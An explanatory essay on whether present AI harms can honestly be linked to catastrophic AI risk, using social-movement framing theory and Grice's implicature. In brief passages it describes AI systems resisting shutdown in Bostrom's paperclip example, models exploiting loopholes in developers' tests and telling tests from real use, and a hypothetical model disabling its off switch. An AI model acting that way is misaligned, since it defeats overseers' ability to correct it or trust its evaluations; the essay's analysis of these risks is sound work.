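# Can concerns about present AI harms be honestly linked to catastrophic AI risk?

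## Present AI harms, catastrophic risks and the two fields that study them

Public arguments about artificial intelligence (AI) concern two kinds of damage. Systems already in use put some people out of work, treat some groups worse than others and make false content cheap to produce. Many researchers also fear a later catastrophe in which people lose control of AI, or of their own societies. Campaigners and politicians often present today's damage as a sign or a cause of that catastrophe.

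PauseAI, which wants a pause in the development of the most dangerous AI systems, links job loss to catastrophic risk in its 2026 campaign page *AI is not just coming for your job*. It tells readers that AI companies are racing to automate every job, and adds, "And job loss is only the tip of the iceberg." It then discusses systems that their own builders do not know how to keep under human control, and human extinction.

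An iceberg is a single block of ice, so the metaphor implies that job loss and loss of control are parts of one thing. PauseAI argues that they are connected because the same race between companies produces both, and because people who no longer do the work may no longer have "a seat at the table". Either reason could be true without the other, so readers have to judge each separately and decide what kind of catastrophe it would make more likely.

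### Harms that AI systems already do

Present harms are those that AI systems already cause. According to the TUC, the federation of British trade unions, TikTok announced more than 400 redundancies in its London content moderation team in August 2025, and cited AI and offshoring. The announcement came a week before the workers were due to vote on forming a union. So even in this well-documented case, it is unclear how many of the jobs were lost to AI.

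Forecasts are a different kind of evidence. *The Big Tech Oligarchs War Against Workers* (2025), a report by the minority staff of the HELP Committee, the US Senate committee that covers labour, warned that AI and automation could replace nearly 100 million American jobs in ten years. The staff got the number by asking ChatGPT to predict which tasks in federal job descriptions a machine could do. Economists disagree about the overall effect. beSpacific's *We Must Act Now* (2026) relays a Wall Street Journal survey of 16 economists, in which half expected no net change in jobs, five expected net losses and three expected net growth.

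Bias here means that a system works worse for some groups of people or disadvantages them. In *Whose Safety?*, Silva and Oduro (2026) cite several papers, the latest from 2025, which found that toxicity filters and alignment training harm racialised users, especially speakers of African American English. Alignment training teaches a model to behave as its developers want, so some of this harm comes from a method meant to make models safer. They also cite an older case in which a health algorithm in use referred too few Black patients for care.

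The best-documented harm from AI misinformation is the deception of individuals. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a review that grew out of the 2023 summit of governments at Bletchley Park, finds ample evidence that people use AI to make content for scams, fraud and blackmail, but little systematic data on how often. It also reports experimental evidence that AI-generated content can influence people as effectively as human writing. A claim that AI has already changed what a whole public believes would need evidence from outside the laboratory.

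### Catastrophe by takeover and catastrophe by degrees

Catastrophic risk is the possibility of harm on the scale of a whole society or of humanity. Existential risk is the subset that threatens human survival or could permanently destroy humanity's prospects. Kasirzadeh (2024), in *Two Types of AI Existential Risk*, follows the philosopher Toby Ord in counting both extinction and an unrecoverable decline in humanity's potential to thrive as existential. By that definition, a future in which everyone lives but no one can ever again change how society runs could qualify. The best-known public text on the subject, the Center for AI Safety's *Statement on AI Risk* (2023), is narrower. It calls for treating the risk of extinction from AI as a global priority alongside pandemics and nuclear war, but doesn't describe how extinction would come about.

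Most accounts of how AI could cause a catastrophe start from misalignment, in which an AI system pursues aims or behaves in ways that its developers or users did not intend. Kasirzadeh sets out the two premises of the classic argument. The orthogonality thesis holds that a system's intelligence does not determine its goals, so a very capable system could have almost any goal, including a harmful one. The instrumental convergence thesis holds that very different goals call for the same intermediate steps, such as staying switched on and acquiring resources. In Nick Bostrom's thought experiment, which combines the two premises, a superintelligent system told to make as many paperclips as possible would have reason to stop people from turning it off and to take the materials they live on. It could do this without malice, because its goal leaves out everything else people care about.

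Kasirzadeh calls this the decisive hypothesis, because the catastrophe is one abrupt event, and contrasts it with an accumulative hypothesis. In the accumulative version, AI causes many smaller disruptions that weaken democratic institutions, markets and social trust. These systems depend on one another, so once they are fragile enough, a modest shock spreads from one to the next until society collapses beyond repair. Kasirzadeh lists misinformation, discrimination and the displacement of workers among the social risks that could build up this way, so in this version present harms are part of what causes the catastrophe. The hypothesis is weakest on the threshold for collapse. Kasirzadeh leaves open how to set it, and without one it is hard to tell a society heading for collapse from one with serious but survivable problems.

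Kulveit and colleagues (2025), in *Gradual Disempowerment*, describe a slow route that does not depend on a final shock. In their account, people gradually lose the ability to steer their economy, culture and government as AI takes over roles that people used to fill, and no system has to seize power. Slow scenarios still rest on a demanding premise, though they can sound more modest than a takeover. *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026), a critique of both accounts, finds that they take uninterrupted progress in AI for granted.

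"Loss of control" can refer to any of this, which makes the phrase ambiguous in public argument. Bengio and colleagues reserve it for cases where AI systems operate outside anyone's control and regaining control is extremely costly or impossible. *AI Loss of Control Incident Management* (2026) adopts their definition because it excludes less serious events. *Signals in the Noise* (2026) uses the term much more loosely, so that a chatbot bypassing one of its guardrails is technically a loss-of-control event. *Reframing AI Loss of Control* (2026) argues that disruption alone can cause people to lose control, without any AI gaining it.

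The difference between sudden and gradual catastrophe matters because a present harm may be evidence for one and not the other. If AI took half of all office jobs, that would be direct evidence about whether governments and companies still need their citizens and workers, the subject of the gradual account. It would be much weaker evidence about whether an AI system will develop its own goals and act on them against its operators. A campaigner who shows that people are less needed and concludes that a system will act against its operators has left out part of the argument.

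### AI ethics and AI safety

AI ethics is the research and advocacy community centred on fairness, accountability and the social effects of deployed systems. Its researchers ask who is harmed, who is responsible and how affected people can contest decisions. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh (2026), in *Bridging the Gap in the Responsible AI Divides*, compared 3,555 papers from AI ethics and AI safety. They found that injustice, racial disparity and facial recognition appeared almost exclusively in ethics papers, as did methods that involve affected people in designing a system. Ethics researchers audit systems in use and study their users more often than safety researchers do, although automated measurements are common in both fields. The field's best-known conferences are FAccT (on fairness, accountability and transparency) and AIES (on AI, ethics and society), but Silva and Oduro, who classified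 69,290 conference papers from 2020 to 2025, found about two thirds of ethics papers at general machine-learning and language-technology conferences.

The AI safety community studies unintended behaviour in AI systems, especially very capable ones, and catastrophic risk. Its researchers ask whether a system will do what its developers intend and, if it does not, whether people can detect this and still stop it. In Silva and Oduro's count, 72% of safety papers were on interpretability (working out what happens inside a model), red-teaming (attacking a model to find its faults) or alignment training. Only 28 of 2,182 dealt mainly with control, scheming, dangerous capabilities or biological risk, the subjects closest to the field's public warnings. That number probably understates the work on these subjects, since safety researchers publish much of it as preprints and blog posts, and the field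 has no peer-reviewed conference of its own. Safety papers mostly appear at large machine-learning conferences such as NeurIPS and ICML.

Both communities use the word "alignment", but according to *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research* (2025), safety researchers see it as a problem of control, while ethics researchers see it as a problem of justice. A later section explains how the fields came to divide.

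### The dispute over what "AI safety" means

Not everyone would accept the descriptions above, because researchers disagree about what AI safety covers. In *What Is AI Safety?*, Harding and Kirk-Giannini (2025) defend the broadest definition, the "Safety Conception", under which a project belongs to AI safety if and only if it aims to prevent or reduce harms from AI systems. Work on bias and misinformation then belongs to the field as much as work on AI takeover does. They contrast this with a "Catastrophic Conception", which limits the field mainly to catastrophic risks from future systems, and an "Engineering Conception", which includes only work that uses the methods of safety engineering. They argue that many safety researchers endorse the broad definition when asked but follow a narrower one in practice.

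They give two reasons for preferring the broad one. First, it explains why the field's typical projects belong together. Interpretability, for example, has no special tie to catastrophe. The harms also overlap, since a language model produces both hate speech and bomb-making instructions because of what its training text contained. Second, a community that ranks projects purely by the harm they would prevent should do better than one that rules some out in advance. To the objection that work on catastrophe would then suffer, they reply that it would keep its priority wherever it would prevent the most harm, though they suspect that it often would not.

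The practical argument is weaker than the explanatory one. Ranking projects by harm prevented will, almost by definition, prevent more harm if people can do the ranking. But the ranking requires weighing documented injuries to some people against an uncertain chance of losing everything, and the two communities disagree about how to do that.

*AI Safety for Everyone* (Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh, 2025) reviews 383 papers, most of them peer-reviewed, and sorts the risks they address into eight types. The most common was noise and outliers, such as a classifier failing on corrupted images. Papers that directly discuss existential risk fell into the least common type, undesirable behaviour. Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh conclude that tying the field to existential risk may shut out researchers with other motives, mislead the public about what the field does, and turn people who doubt predictions of catastrophe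 against safety measures in general. However, their method favours a broad result. They searched for words beginning with "safe", "robust" and "align", which also picks up plenty of ordinary engineering. Their search stopped in November 2023 and left out the online forums where much of the discussion of catastrophe takes place.

Silva and Oduro chose a narrow definition because most AI companies' safety frameworks use it to decide which risks require action. They put ordinary robustness in a separate class and found that only 11% of safety papers mention harm to people or social groups. Official usage has also changed. The 2025 edition of the International AI Safety Report covered bias, privacy, copyright and environmental effects. The 2026 edition leaves these to other bodies but keeps chapters on labour markets and AI-generated content, so by its standard AI safety includes job loss and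 false content but not bias.

If AI safety covers all harm from AI, then "bias is an AI safety problem" is true by definition. Readers could mistake that statement for evidence linking bias to catastrophic risk, but it doesn't show whether biased systems make a catastrophe more likely.

### How much is still speculative in late 2026

AI has advanced so quickly that judgements of what is far-fetched soon go out of date. In February 2026, Bengio and colleagues wrote that AI agents (systems that carry out tasks on their own) could reliably finish some programming tasks that take a person about half an hour. By November, the evaluation organisation METR, in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly and are getting harder to measure* (2026), put the best public models at up to 27 hours. METR's figure is the length of task that a model completes half the time, so the two are not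 directly comparable, but on METR's measure the figure was about one hour in March 2025.

AI models also already behave in unintended ways. Bengio and colleagues report that models now more often exploit loopholes in developers' tests and distinguish tests from real use. Takeover and irreversible disempowerment remain predictions. As models become more capable, these outcomes become easier to take seriously, but this does not establish that a given present harm leads to them.

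### Why the link has to be honest as well as persuasive

Much of the American public already believes that AI threatens both jobs and human survival. Sanders, in the 2026 newspaper article *AI Is a Threat to Everything the American People Hold Dear*, cites a poll in which 70% expected AI to lead to fewer jobs. *Bernie Sanders Declares National Emergency Over AI, Demands Ban* (Giella, 2026) reports another in which about two in three saw at least a moderate risk that advanced AI could destroy humanity. People who hold both beliefs may accept a link between them without asking for much evidence, so a message's success in persuading them is not good evidence that the link is real.

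The evidence a claim needs depends on how it links present harms to catastrophic risk. The subheading of the senator's article is a list: "It kills jobs, equality, connection, democracy and maybe the human race." It is accurate if each item is accurate. *The Pro-Human AI Declaration* (2026), a statement with more than 900 individual signatories, describes a sequence in which AI replaces people as creators and companions, "then in most jobs and decision-making roles", while power gathers in unaccountable institutions. A sequence needs evidence that each stage leads to the next. PauseAI describes a single race, which needs evidence of a shared cause. Sociologists use the term "frame" for this kind of interpretation, which says what is wrong, who is responsible and what should be done.

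Honesty also requires telling supporters what they are joining. A translator who has lost work to AI might join PauseAI hoping to get it back. PauseAI says on its page, "This is not a campaign to save any one job", and explains that it demands a pause on the most dangerous systems. Without that explanation, it might have recruited just as many people, but some would have joined for a goal they had never agreed to. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh, in their 2026 paper, warn of the same fault among researchers and institutions, who may use the other community's concerns as "rhetorical cover" without changing their own priorities.

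## How social movements connect one concern to another

The sociological idea of a frame comes from Erving Goffman's *Frame Analysis* (1974). Goffman used "frame" for the scheme of interpretation with which people answer the question "What is going on here?", as they do all day without noticing. Someone who sees a man running down a street, for example, may take him for a thief, a jogger or a commuter late for a train, and will react accordingly.

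Sociologists who study protest took up the idea in the 1980s because hardship alone does not explain who protests. Suppose a company lays off two translators and gives their work to an AI system. One thinks she should have learned another skill, while the other thinks the company put profit before its staff and the law should have stopped it. Both have lost their jobs, but only the second has a reason to join a campaign.

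### Frame alignment

Snow, Rochford and colleagues turned this observation into a theory of recruitment in *Frame Alignment Processes, Micromobilization, and Movement Participation* (1986). They used "frame alignment" to mean a fit between a person's interests, values and beliefs and an organisation's activities, goals and ideology. They drew on fieldwork in the peace movement, several neighbourhood movements and two religious movements, Hare Krishna and the Buddhist group Nichiren Shoshu.

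Their central claim is that some alignment is necessary for any kind of participation. They did not claim that it is enough, and plenty of people agree with a campaign without ever going to a meeting. Fieldwork is good for learning how activists and recruits talk to each other, but it gives weaker support to a claim of necessity, because a researcher who spends years with a movement mostly meets people who joined. If the researcher then treats joining as proof of alignment, no observation could count against the claim.

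### The three framing tasks

In *Framing Processes and Social Movements* (2000), a review of framing research, Benford and Snow describe three tasks for activists. Diagnostic framing identifies a problem and who or what caused it. Prognostic framing proposes a remedy, or at least a plan of attack. Motivational framing gives people a reason to act together. In *What a Good Idea! Ideologies and Frames in Social Movement Research*, Oliver and Johnston trace this scheme, which is older than frame theory, to a 1973 textbook by John Wilson.

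People who agree about a problem often disagree about its cause, and the cause they choose narrows the remedies that seem reasonable. On its campaign page about jobs, PauseAI blames a race between AI companies, so a pause is a natural remedy. A reader who thinks companies automate because the tax system favours software over wages would want tax reform instead, and might see a pause as irrelevant. People can also blame one institution and be angry with another. Benford and Snow report a survey of Dutch farmers who blamed the European Union for their troubles but were angry with their own government.

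Calling people to act can be harder when the threat is very large. In *You Could Be the 100th Monkey*, Benford (1993) drew on a four-year field study of the nuclear disarmament movement and found that activists explained their involvement by how severe and urgent the threat was, whether action could work and whether people had a duty to act. Stressing severity and urgency made the activists themselves feel less able to prevent a nuclear war, and they made up for this by appealing to duty. A campaigner who moves from job loss to human extinction probably takes the same risk, because workers who can imagine what a union might do about redundancies may have no idea what anyone could do about extinction.

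### Bridging, amplification, extension and transformation

Snow and colleagues identified four processes that produce alignment. The processes differ in what people believe at the start and in whether the audience or the organisation has to change.

Frame bridging connects two compatible but previously unconnected frames without changing either. The audience already shares the organiser's view, or holds a compatible one, and only lacks a connection to the campaign. The organiser supplies that connection with a mailing, a joint letter or a shared platform, and people then see that they can pursue their existing views together. Benford and Snow give the example of West German activists who, in the late 1980s, linked their campaign against the World Bank and the International Monetary Fund to the existing concerns of peace, ecology, women's, neighbourhood and labour groups.

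An AI safety group might try the same with a trade union: "You want employers to disclose how they use AI on your members, we want developers to disclose what their most powerful models can do, and one law could require both." This fails if the two frames are incompatible. For example, a union that wants a say in how employers introduce AI could find that its partner wants to stop the technology altogether.

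Frame amplification clarifies or strengthens a belief or value that people already hold so that they act on it. Before this, they may not connect the belief with the campaign, or may not feel it strongly enough to do anything. The organiser emphasises the belief without changing its content, often through a slogan such as "Homeless, Not Helpless". In an example from Benford and Snow, white separatists spoke of "love", "pride" and "heritage preservation" to shed the stigma of white supremacy. Amplification can make almost any cause sound respectable because most people value things like love and pride.

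An AI campaigner might write, "You believe that people should make the decisions that shape their lives, so don't let companies build systems that nobody can switch off." The usual mistake in such appeals is to assume that everyone means the same thing by a word. FrameWorks Institute's *Claiming Contested Values* (2026) warns against treating values as "magic words", since people understand a word like "freedom" in different ways and hearing it does not lead them to support a particular policy. The word "control" has the same weakness. A warehouse worker may take it to mean a say over shifts, while a safety researcher may take it to mean the ability to shut down a model.

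In frame extension, a movement's organisers add to its stated aims a concern that potential supporters already have but the movement has not worked on. The new supporters come to believe that the movement works for their cause too, though they may not share its original one. Leaders do not always control the process. Benford and Snow describe how ordinary members of the American labour movement widened its aims between 1866 and 1886, and how the movement became unstable when its leaders disliked the result.

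An extension for AI could read, "Our campaign to pause the most dangerous AI systems will now also fight for translators who have lost work." An organisation that says this commits itself to doing something for translators. The extension fails if existing members resent the new commitment, or if the organisation never acts on it and the translators notice.

Frame transformation replaces people's understanding of an issue with a new one. Organisers need it when their audience holds a belief that conflicts with their frame or leaves no room for it. According to Oliver and Johnston, the examples in the 1986 paper come from religious movements, whose converts reinterpreted their own life stories. Benford and Snow add a political case, in which a Black feminist collective used FBI statistics and social science research to try to overturn racist and sexist myths about rape.

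An AI campaign attempting a transformation might tell an unemployed translator, "You think you lost your job to a cheaper tool, but you lost it to the first stage of humanity losing control." Few people will change their understanding that much because of one sentence. Oliver and Johnston describe Brazilian opponents of dams who moved from a struggle over land to an ecological one in the 1980s. That shift took a long period of debate and political education, in which they had to rebuild their whole theory of society. The translator would likewise have to accept several claims about how economies and AI will develop, and the campaign's sentence contains no argument for any of them.

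### Telling bridging from extension

A link between present harms and catastrophic risk can be a bridge, an extension or an attempted transformation, depending on what the audience believed before hearing the message and whether the organisation changed its aims. If people already held both frames and the aims stayed the same, the link is a bridge. If the organisation took on a new aim to attract people who cared about it, the link is an extension. If the audience had to acquire a new understanding of the issue, the organiser was attempting a transformation.

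Opinion polls show that many Americans worry about both jobs and extinction, but these worries alone do not make them a ready audience for bridging. A frame includes a cause and a remedy as well as a worry. Someone may blame job losses on employers, want stronger unions, and have no view about what to do about extinction. To enlist that person in a campaign for a pause, an organiser has to supply a second diagnosis and a remedy, not just connect two existing views.

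The same sentence can also connect concerns in different ways for different audiences. In a letter to a union whose members have already voted for limits on advanced AI, "AI threatens our jobs and our future" bridges two concerns the members already hold. In a letter to a translators' association that has never discussed advanced AI, it suggests that the campaign will defend translators. This is an extension if the campaign has adopted that aim, but otherwise it only looks like one to the translators.

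An extension changes what the organisation is for and how it spends its money, so existing members have a stake in the decision as well as the newcomers. A bridge requires only that the two frames be compatible, so calling an extension a bridge understates what the link involves.

### What makes a frame resonate

A frame resonates when its audience finds it believable and relevant to them. Benford and Snow divide believability into three factors. The first is consistency, which means that an organisation's claims agree with one another and with its conduct. During the Chinese democracy movement of 1989, many citizens saw that the students in Tiananmen Square acted as they had publicly said they would, while the government's policies did not match its claims. The American anti-abortion group Operation Rescue professed nonviolence but used tactics that broke with the nonviolent tradition, which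 limited its wider support. A campaign against replacing writers with AI would have the same problem if it used AI to write its leaflets.

Empirical credibility is how well a frame appears to fit events in the world. Campaigners can point to a redundancy notice but not to a future loss of control, which explains much of the appeal of present harms to them. However, the visible evidence may bear on only part of the claim. TikTok's redundancies in London are evidence about content moderators, but a reader can easily treat them as support for a prediction about humanity in the same paragraph.

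The speaker's credibility matters too. Disarmament groups invited former members of the defence establishment, such as Admiral Eugene Carroll and Daniel Ellsberg, to speak at rallies and press conferences. A former researcher from an AI company could do the same today. But audiences may not notice that someone who knows how to train a model has no special knowledge of labour markets.

A believable frame can still fail to move people if it is remote from their experience. In the Czech Republic of the 1990s, many women rejected feminist appeals to equality because the communist state had imposed paid work on them in the name of equality, on top of their work at home. Ketelaars (2016), in *What strikes the responsive chord*, found that frames about everyday life resonated more with protest participants than abstract, technical or distant ones. Frames that blamed a specific person or organisation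 also resonated more than those that blamed a general actor or an intangible cause. Her respondents were already protesting, so people who don't protest may respond differently. Benford and Snow add that a frame has more force when it draws on values central to people's lives and on stories familiar in their culture.

Ketelaars's findings suggest a trade-off for anyone who campaigns about gradual disempowerment, which has no single culprit. The message "This company replaced you" should resonate better than a description of a slow, general process, but it leaves out most of the theory.

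### Overextension

An extension goes too far when the added issue dilutes or discredits the original one, but breadth alone is not a fault. Benford and Snow cite a hypothesis from Gerhards and Rucht, the sociologists who studied the West German campaigns, that a frame covering more problems can reach more social groups and so mobilise more people. Gerhards and Rucht added that people must be able to see a plausible connection between the problems.

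Dilution happens when an organisation has to divide its time, money and public attention among more causes. Discredit happens when doubt about one claim spreads to another, and in a campaign about AI it could run in either direction. A worker who finds extinction far-fetched may start to doubt the redundancy figures on the same leaflet. A careful argument about loss of control could also lose credibility by appearing beside a weak jobs forecast, such as the one that US Senate committee staff got from ChatGPT.

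Two of the studies that Benford and Snow review linked extension to more disputes within movements over ideological purity, efficiency and turf. One studied a movement to reform Catholic worship, and the other studied the disarmament movement. Two cases are too few to show how often this happens, or whether gaining the new supporters was worth the disputes.

### Disputes in the nuclear disarmament movement

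The disarmament movement of the 1980s is a close historical parallel to AI campaigns. Its members also warned of a catastrophe that had not happened, relied on technical experts and came from very different political traditions. Benford's fieldwork among peace groups in Austin, Texas, led to a second paper in 1993, about the groups' arguments with one another. According to Benford and Snow's summary, he sorted these disputes into three types.

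Diagnostic disputes were about what was wrong and who was to blame. Some groups blamed a general decline in morality. Others blamed runaway technology, the defence industry, capitalism, an outdated system of rival states, or the governments of the United States and the Soviet Union, separately or together. Prognostic disputes were about what to do. Frame resonance disputes were about how to present reality in a way that would mobilise the most people.

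All three kinds of dispute have counterparts in arguments about AI. Activists can disagree about whether to blame particular companies or competition between countries, and about whether to demand a pause or regulation. They can also disagree about whether to lead with jobs when extinction is what worries them most, which is a resonance dispute. Settling that dispute may hide a disagreement of another type, because a coalition can agree that jobs make the better headline without deciding whether job loss is connected to extinction.

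Benford found that disputes were pervasive and that they shaped the movement's structure, its members' shared identity and the relations between its organisations. They harmed the movement but also helped it in some ways, so open disagreement in an AI coalition need not mean that the coalition is failing. Oliver and Johnston read his evidence differently, arguing that most of the disputes reflected a continuing battle between moderates, liberals and leftist radicals, and that these groups' rival theories of society explain more than his three types of dispute do. If they are right, a better slogan would not have ended the disputes.

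The comparison has limits. Benford studied only one city, Austin, where nobody doubted that nuclear weapons existed or could kill millions of people. AI campaigners face a more basic disagreement about whether the catastrophe could happen at all.

### Criticisms of frame theory

Benford (1997), one of the theory's founders, wrote a harsh critique of it, *An Insider's Critique of the Social Movement Framing Perspective*. He conceded that researchers had not shown that frames affect mobilisation. They tended to start with a successful movement, look up what its activists had said and credit the success to those words. They seldom studied frames that failed. They had named dozens of frames without explaining much about how people produce them, and they relied on leaders, newspapers and official documents, so they knew little about what ordinary members thought. Benford also complained that researchers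 wrote about activists as if they had no emotions, including in the 1986 paper. That is a serious omission for anyone applying the theory to messages about human extinction, which presumably persuade partly through fear.

Better evidence came later from a study by Cress and Snow, which Benford and Snow describe. The study compared the effects of organisation, tactics, politics and framing across 15 organisations of homeless people in eight American cities. It found six combinations of conditions that led to success. A strong diagnosis or remedy was the most common condition, and no other appeared in more than three combinations. Benford and Snow accept that one study of this size does not settle the question.

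The same review also covers Valocchi's study of the American civil rights movement, which found that the "rights" frame won out over its rivals because of who controlled the funding and which organisations political elites favoured or repressed, not because it resonated best. So a message about AI may spread widely for reasons other than its wording.

Oliver and Johnston criticize framing theory for leaving out ideology, which they define as a system of meaning that joins theories about how society works to values and to norms about promoting or resisting change. A frame contains much less. Both sides of the American abortion debate use a rights frame, one for the foetus and the other for the woman, though their ideologies are opposed. Researchers who treat "frame" and "ideology" as synonyms cannot describe a case like this.

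Oliver and Johnston also object that frame theory makes persuasion look like marketing, because in bridging, amplification and extension, activists take the audience's beliefs largely as given and change how they present their cause. They argue that people instead learn an ideology over time, from other people, by reading and debating.

Snow and Benford replied in the same journal with *Clarifying the Relationship between Framing and Ideology*. They admitted that they had glossed over how frames relate to ideologies, but denied proposing to replace one concept with the other. In their view, an ideology is a cultural resource, a stock of beliefs and values from which activists build frames. They rejected the idea that frames are structures inside individual heads, and insisted that activists reason when they debate a frame.

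The two sides ended up agreeing that framing and ideology are both needed concepts, and *A conceptual framework for ideology beyond the left and right* (Joseph, Williams and Lazer, 2026) still treats framing as a process separate from ideology. The reply convincingly answers the charge of abandoning ideology, since Snow and Benford had used both terms from the start. It is less convincing on the complaint about marketing. Activists may well reason with one another about a frame, but the theory offers no way to judge whether they reason well.

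### Whether a frame works and whether it is true

Benford and Snow argue that a claim's resonance depends on whether some group of people can read events as evidence for it, which they call empirical credibility. They write that the issue is "not whether diagnostic and prognostic claims are actually factual or valid". Their main example is the Heaven's Gate cult, whose members killed themselves in the belief that a spacecraft trailing a comet would take them to heaven. The members could point to a real comet, so for them the frame had empirical credibility.

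Sociologists have good reason to work this way, since they need to explain movements with false beliefs as well as those with true ones. But this approach doesn't establish whether job loss really leads to disempowerment. That claim could be wrong even if it is consistent, comes from a respected speaker and matches what workers have seen for themselves. It could also be right but persuade nobody, because the mechanism is abstract and has no villain.

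Oliver and Johnston come closer to a way of judging whether such a connection is sound. They hold that the theories inside an ideology are open to the same standards of logic and evidence as any other theory, which would include a campaigner's theory of how present harms lead to catastrophe. Applying those standards, and deciding what an honest campaigner owes an audience, is a separate task from describing frame alignment. An organiser can use the same four alignment processes, and succeed, whether the connection between two harms is real or invented.

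## Five questions for judging whether a link is honest

To judge whether a claimed link between a present harm and a catastrophe is sound, and whether the speaker is being open about it, readers can ask five questions:

1. Which present harm does the speaker mean, and which catastrophe?
2. What is the claimed connection? The harm might cause the catastrophe, be a risk factor for it, share a cause with it, be evidence for it, share a remedy with it, or only resemble it.
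3. Which premise is weakest, and what supports it?
4. Would fixing one problem help with the other?
5. Would the audience still agree if it knew the speaker's main reason?

This list, including the six kinds of connection, is this reference's own working classification, not an established test. Readers can apply the first four questions to an argument without knowing who made it. The fifth concerns the speaker as well as the argument, and it needs the most justification.

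### Which harm, and which catastrophe?

The claim that AI is hurting people now and could end in disaster is too vague to check. The speaker has to say who is losing what, and whether the disaster is a sudden takeover or a gradual loss of influence. The speaker also has to specify the scale of the harm, because a harm documented in one workplace may not extend to a whole labour market.

Could two people who disagree about AI agree on what would count as the prediction coming true? They could if the prediction were "No government can shut down an AI system that runs its power grid," but not if it were "Humanity loses control."

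### What is the claimed connection?

Each kind of connection needs different evidence.

| Connection | Example of the claim | What would establish it | What would refute it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cause | "Mass unemployment will leave people powerless." | Evidence for every step from the harm to the catastrophe | Cases where the harm went far and the next step did not follow |
| Risk factor | "False content would slow the response to an AI emergency." | Evidence that the catastrophe is likelier, or the response worse, with the harm than without it | Evidence that the harm makes no difference to either |
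| Shared cause | "The same race between companies produces both." | Evidence that the factor drives each problem, so that weakening it would reduce both | Evidence that one of the problems would be just as bad without the factor |
| Evidence | "This failure shows that developers cannot control their models." | Reasons to expect the failure more if the danger is real than if it is not | Reasons to expect the failure equally in both cases |
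| Shared remedy | "Independent audits would catch both problems." | A specific measure that would reduce both | Evidence that the measure works on only one, or that each problem needs a different version of it |
| Resemblance | "In both cases a machine does what nobody wanted." | An accurate description of the common feature | Evidence that one of the cases lacks the feature |

Speakers often claim a cause when they have evidence only for a risk factor. Poor street lighting, for example, makes accidents more likely but doesn't cause them by itself. In Kasirzadeh's accumulative hypothesis, each social harm is a risk factor in this sense, because none brings society down alone. A risk factor is easier to establish than a cause, but the size of its effect matters. A harm that raised the chance of catastrophe from 5% to 5.1% would qualify, yet an audience that hears only "risk factor" will probably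 imagine a larger increase.

Two problems with a shared cause can also look as if one causes the other, because they get worse together. Suppose competition leads AI companies to sell products that replace workers and to shorten their own safety tests. Layoffs and accidents would then rise together even if neither affected the other, and retraining the laid-off workers would do nothing about the shortened tests.

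A present harm is evidence for a future danger if the harm is more likely when the danger is real than when it isn't. Suppose a reader thinks there is a 10% chance that very capable AI systems would resist being switched off. A chatbot is about equally likely to quote the wrong refund policy whether or not they would, so that error isn't evidence for this particular danger, and the reader should stay at 10%. But if a test shows a model disabling its own off switch, and that result is twice as likely if very capable systems would resist than if they wouldn't, the reader should move to about 18%.

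A shared remedy doesn't show that two problems are connected in any other way. Washing your hands helps prevent both flu and food poisoning, though neither illness leads to the other. Two groups can therefore have good reason to campaign together for one law without having any reason to claim that one harm leads to the other.

A present harm's resemblance to a catastrophe can help explain an unfamiliar idea, but it gives no reason to expect the catastrophe. For the resemblance to be evidence, the speaker would have to show that the same mechanism causes both and will still operate in more capable systems.

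The six kinds can overlap. For example, if a race between companies produces both problems, a wave of layoffs may also be evidence that the race is intense. A speaker who makes two of these claims needs support for each.

### Which premise is weakest?

It helps to write out the argument as a series of steps. Suppose there are four, and a reader gives each an 80% chance of being true if the earlier ones are. The chance that all four are true is 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8, or about 41%. If the last step has only a 20% chance, the total falls to about 10%, and it would be at most 20% even if the other three were certain.

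These numbers are invented, and people rarely have good ones for arguments about AI. But they illustrate why a campaign can gather a lot of evidence without strengthening its conclusion much. Redundancy notices, for example, support only the first step of an argument about job loss, and the doubtful steps usually come later. An informed opponent can best identify the weakest step. It then helps to know whether that step rests on observation, experiment, a historical parallel, expert opinion or only its own plausibility.

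A weak premise does not make the conclusion false, since other arguments may support it. A 10% chance of catastrophe would also be reason enough to act, but the speaker has to present it as a 10% chance.

### Would fixing one problem help with the other?

Would the catastrophe become less likely if the present harm ended tomorrow by the easiest available means? It should if the harm is a cause of the catastrophe or a risk factor for it. If the two only share a cause, the answer depends on whether the fix removes that cause. If the harm is only evidence of the danger, fixing it might even make things worse, because a developer who trains a model to hide a fault removes the warning and leaves the danger in place.

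The answer is therefore a check on the claimed connection. If a speaker says that job loss leads to catastrophe but would be just as worried about catastrophe if every worker kept their job, they probably believe in some other connection.

The test should also apply to measures that prevent a future catastrophe. Such a measure may do nothing for people whom AI systems already harm, and they will want to know this before they support it.

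### Would the audience still agree if it knew the speaker's main reason?

Suppose a union member asks a campaigner, "Are you doing this to save our jobs?" The campaigner, who is mainly worried about human extinction, replies, "We've stood outside this depot every week since the redundancies." The reply is true, but it leaves the union member with the false belief that saving jobs is the campaigner's main aim.

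The philosopher H. P. Grice distinguished what a speaker says from what the speaker means by saying it, and called the second an implicature. In an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Implicature*, Alan asks Barb whether she is going to a party, and she answers, "I have to work." If she does have to work but knows she is going anyway, she has misled Alan without lying.

In Grice's theory, listeners work out an implicature by assuming that the speaker is being truthful, relevant and as informative as the conversation requires. So a campaigner who gives one reason for a petition may imply that it is the main reason. But the encyclopedia also describes a serious problem with the theory: the same reasoning predicts many implicatures that speakers do not intend. A campaigner may therefore have to ask some of a leaflet's readers what they take it to mean.

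Even the word "and" can carry an implicature. *Implicating* (Bianchi, 2013) discusses the sentence "Tom ate the shrimp and got food poisoning", which suggests that the shrimp made Tom ill, although "and" does not mean "because". Grice observed that speakers can cancel such an implicature by adding a few words. Campaigners can therefore test a sentence about two harms by adding "but we don't mean that one leads to the other" and seeing whether it still persuades anyone. If it doesn't, the sentence was relying on a causal claim that they had neither stated nor defended.

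Saul (2021), in *Lying, Misleading, and Negligent Falsehood*, defines a lie as a statement the speaker knows is false and makes to deceive. A deliberately misleading statement is true, but the speaker uses it to give the audience a false belief. Saul also describes negligent misleading, in which a speaker takes too little care over whether a true claim is likely to mislead. Her example is a health official who truthfully announces that confirmed COVID-19 rates are falling, without considering that many listeners don't know about a shortage of tests. Negligence is probably more common than deceit in arguments about AI, because most campaigners believe in the links they describe.

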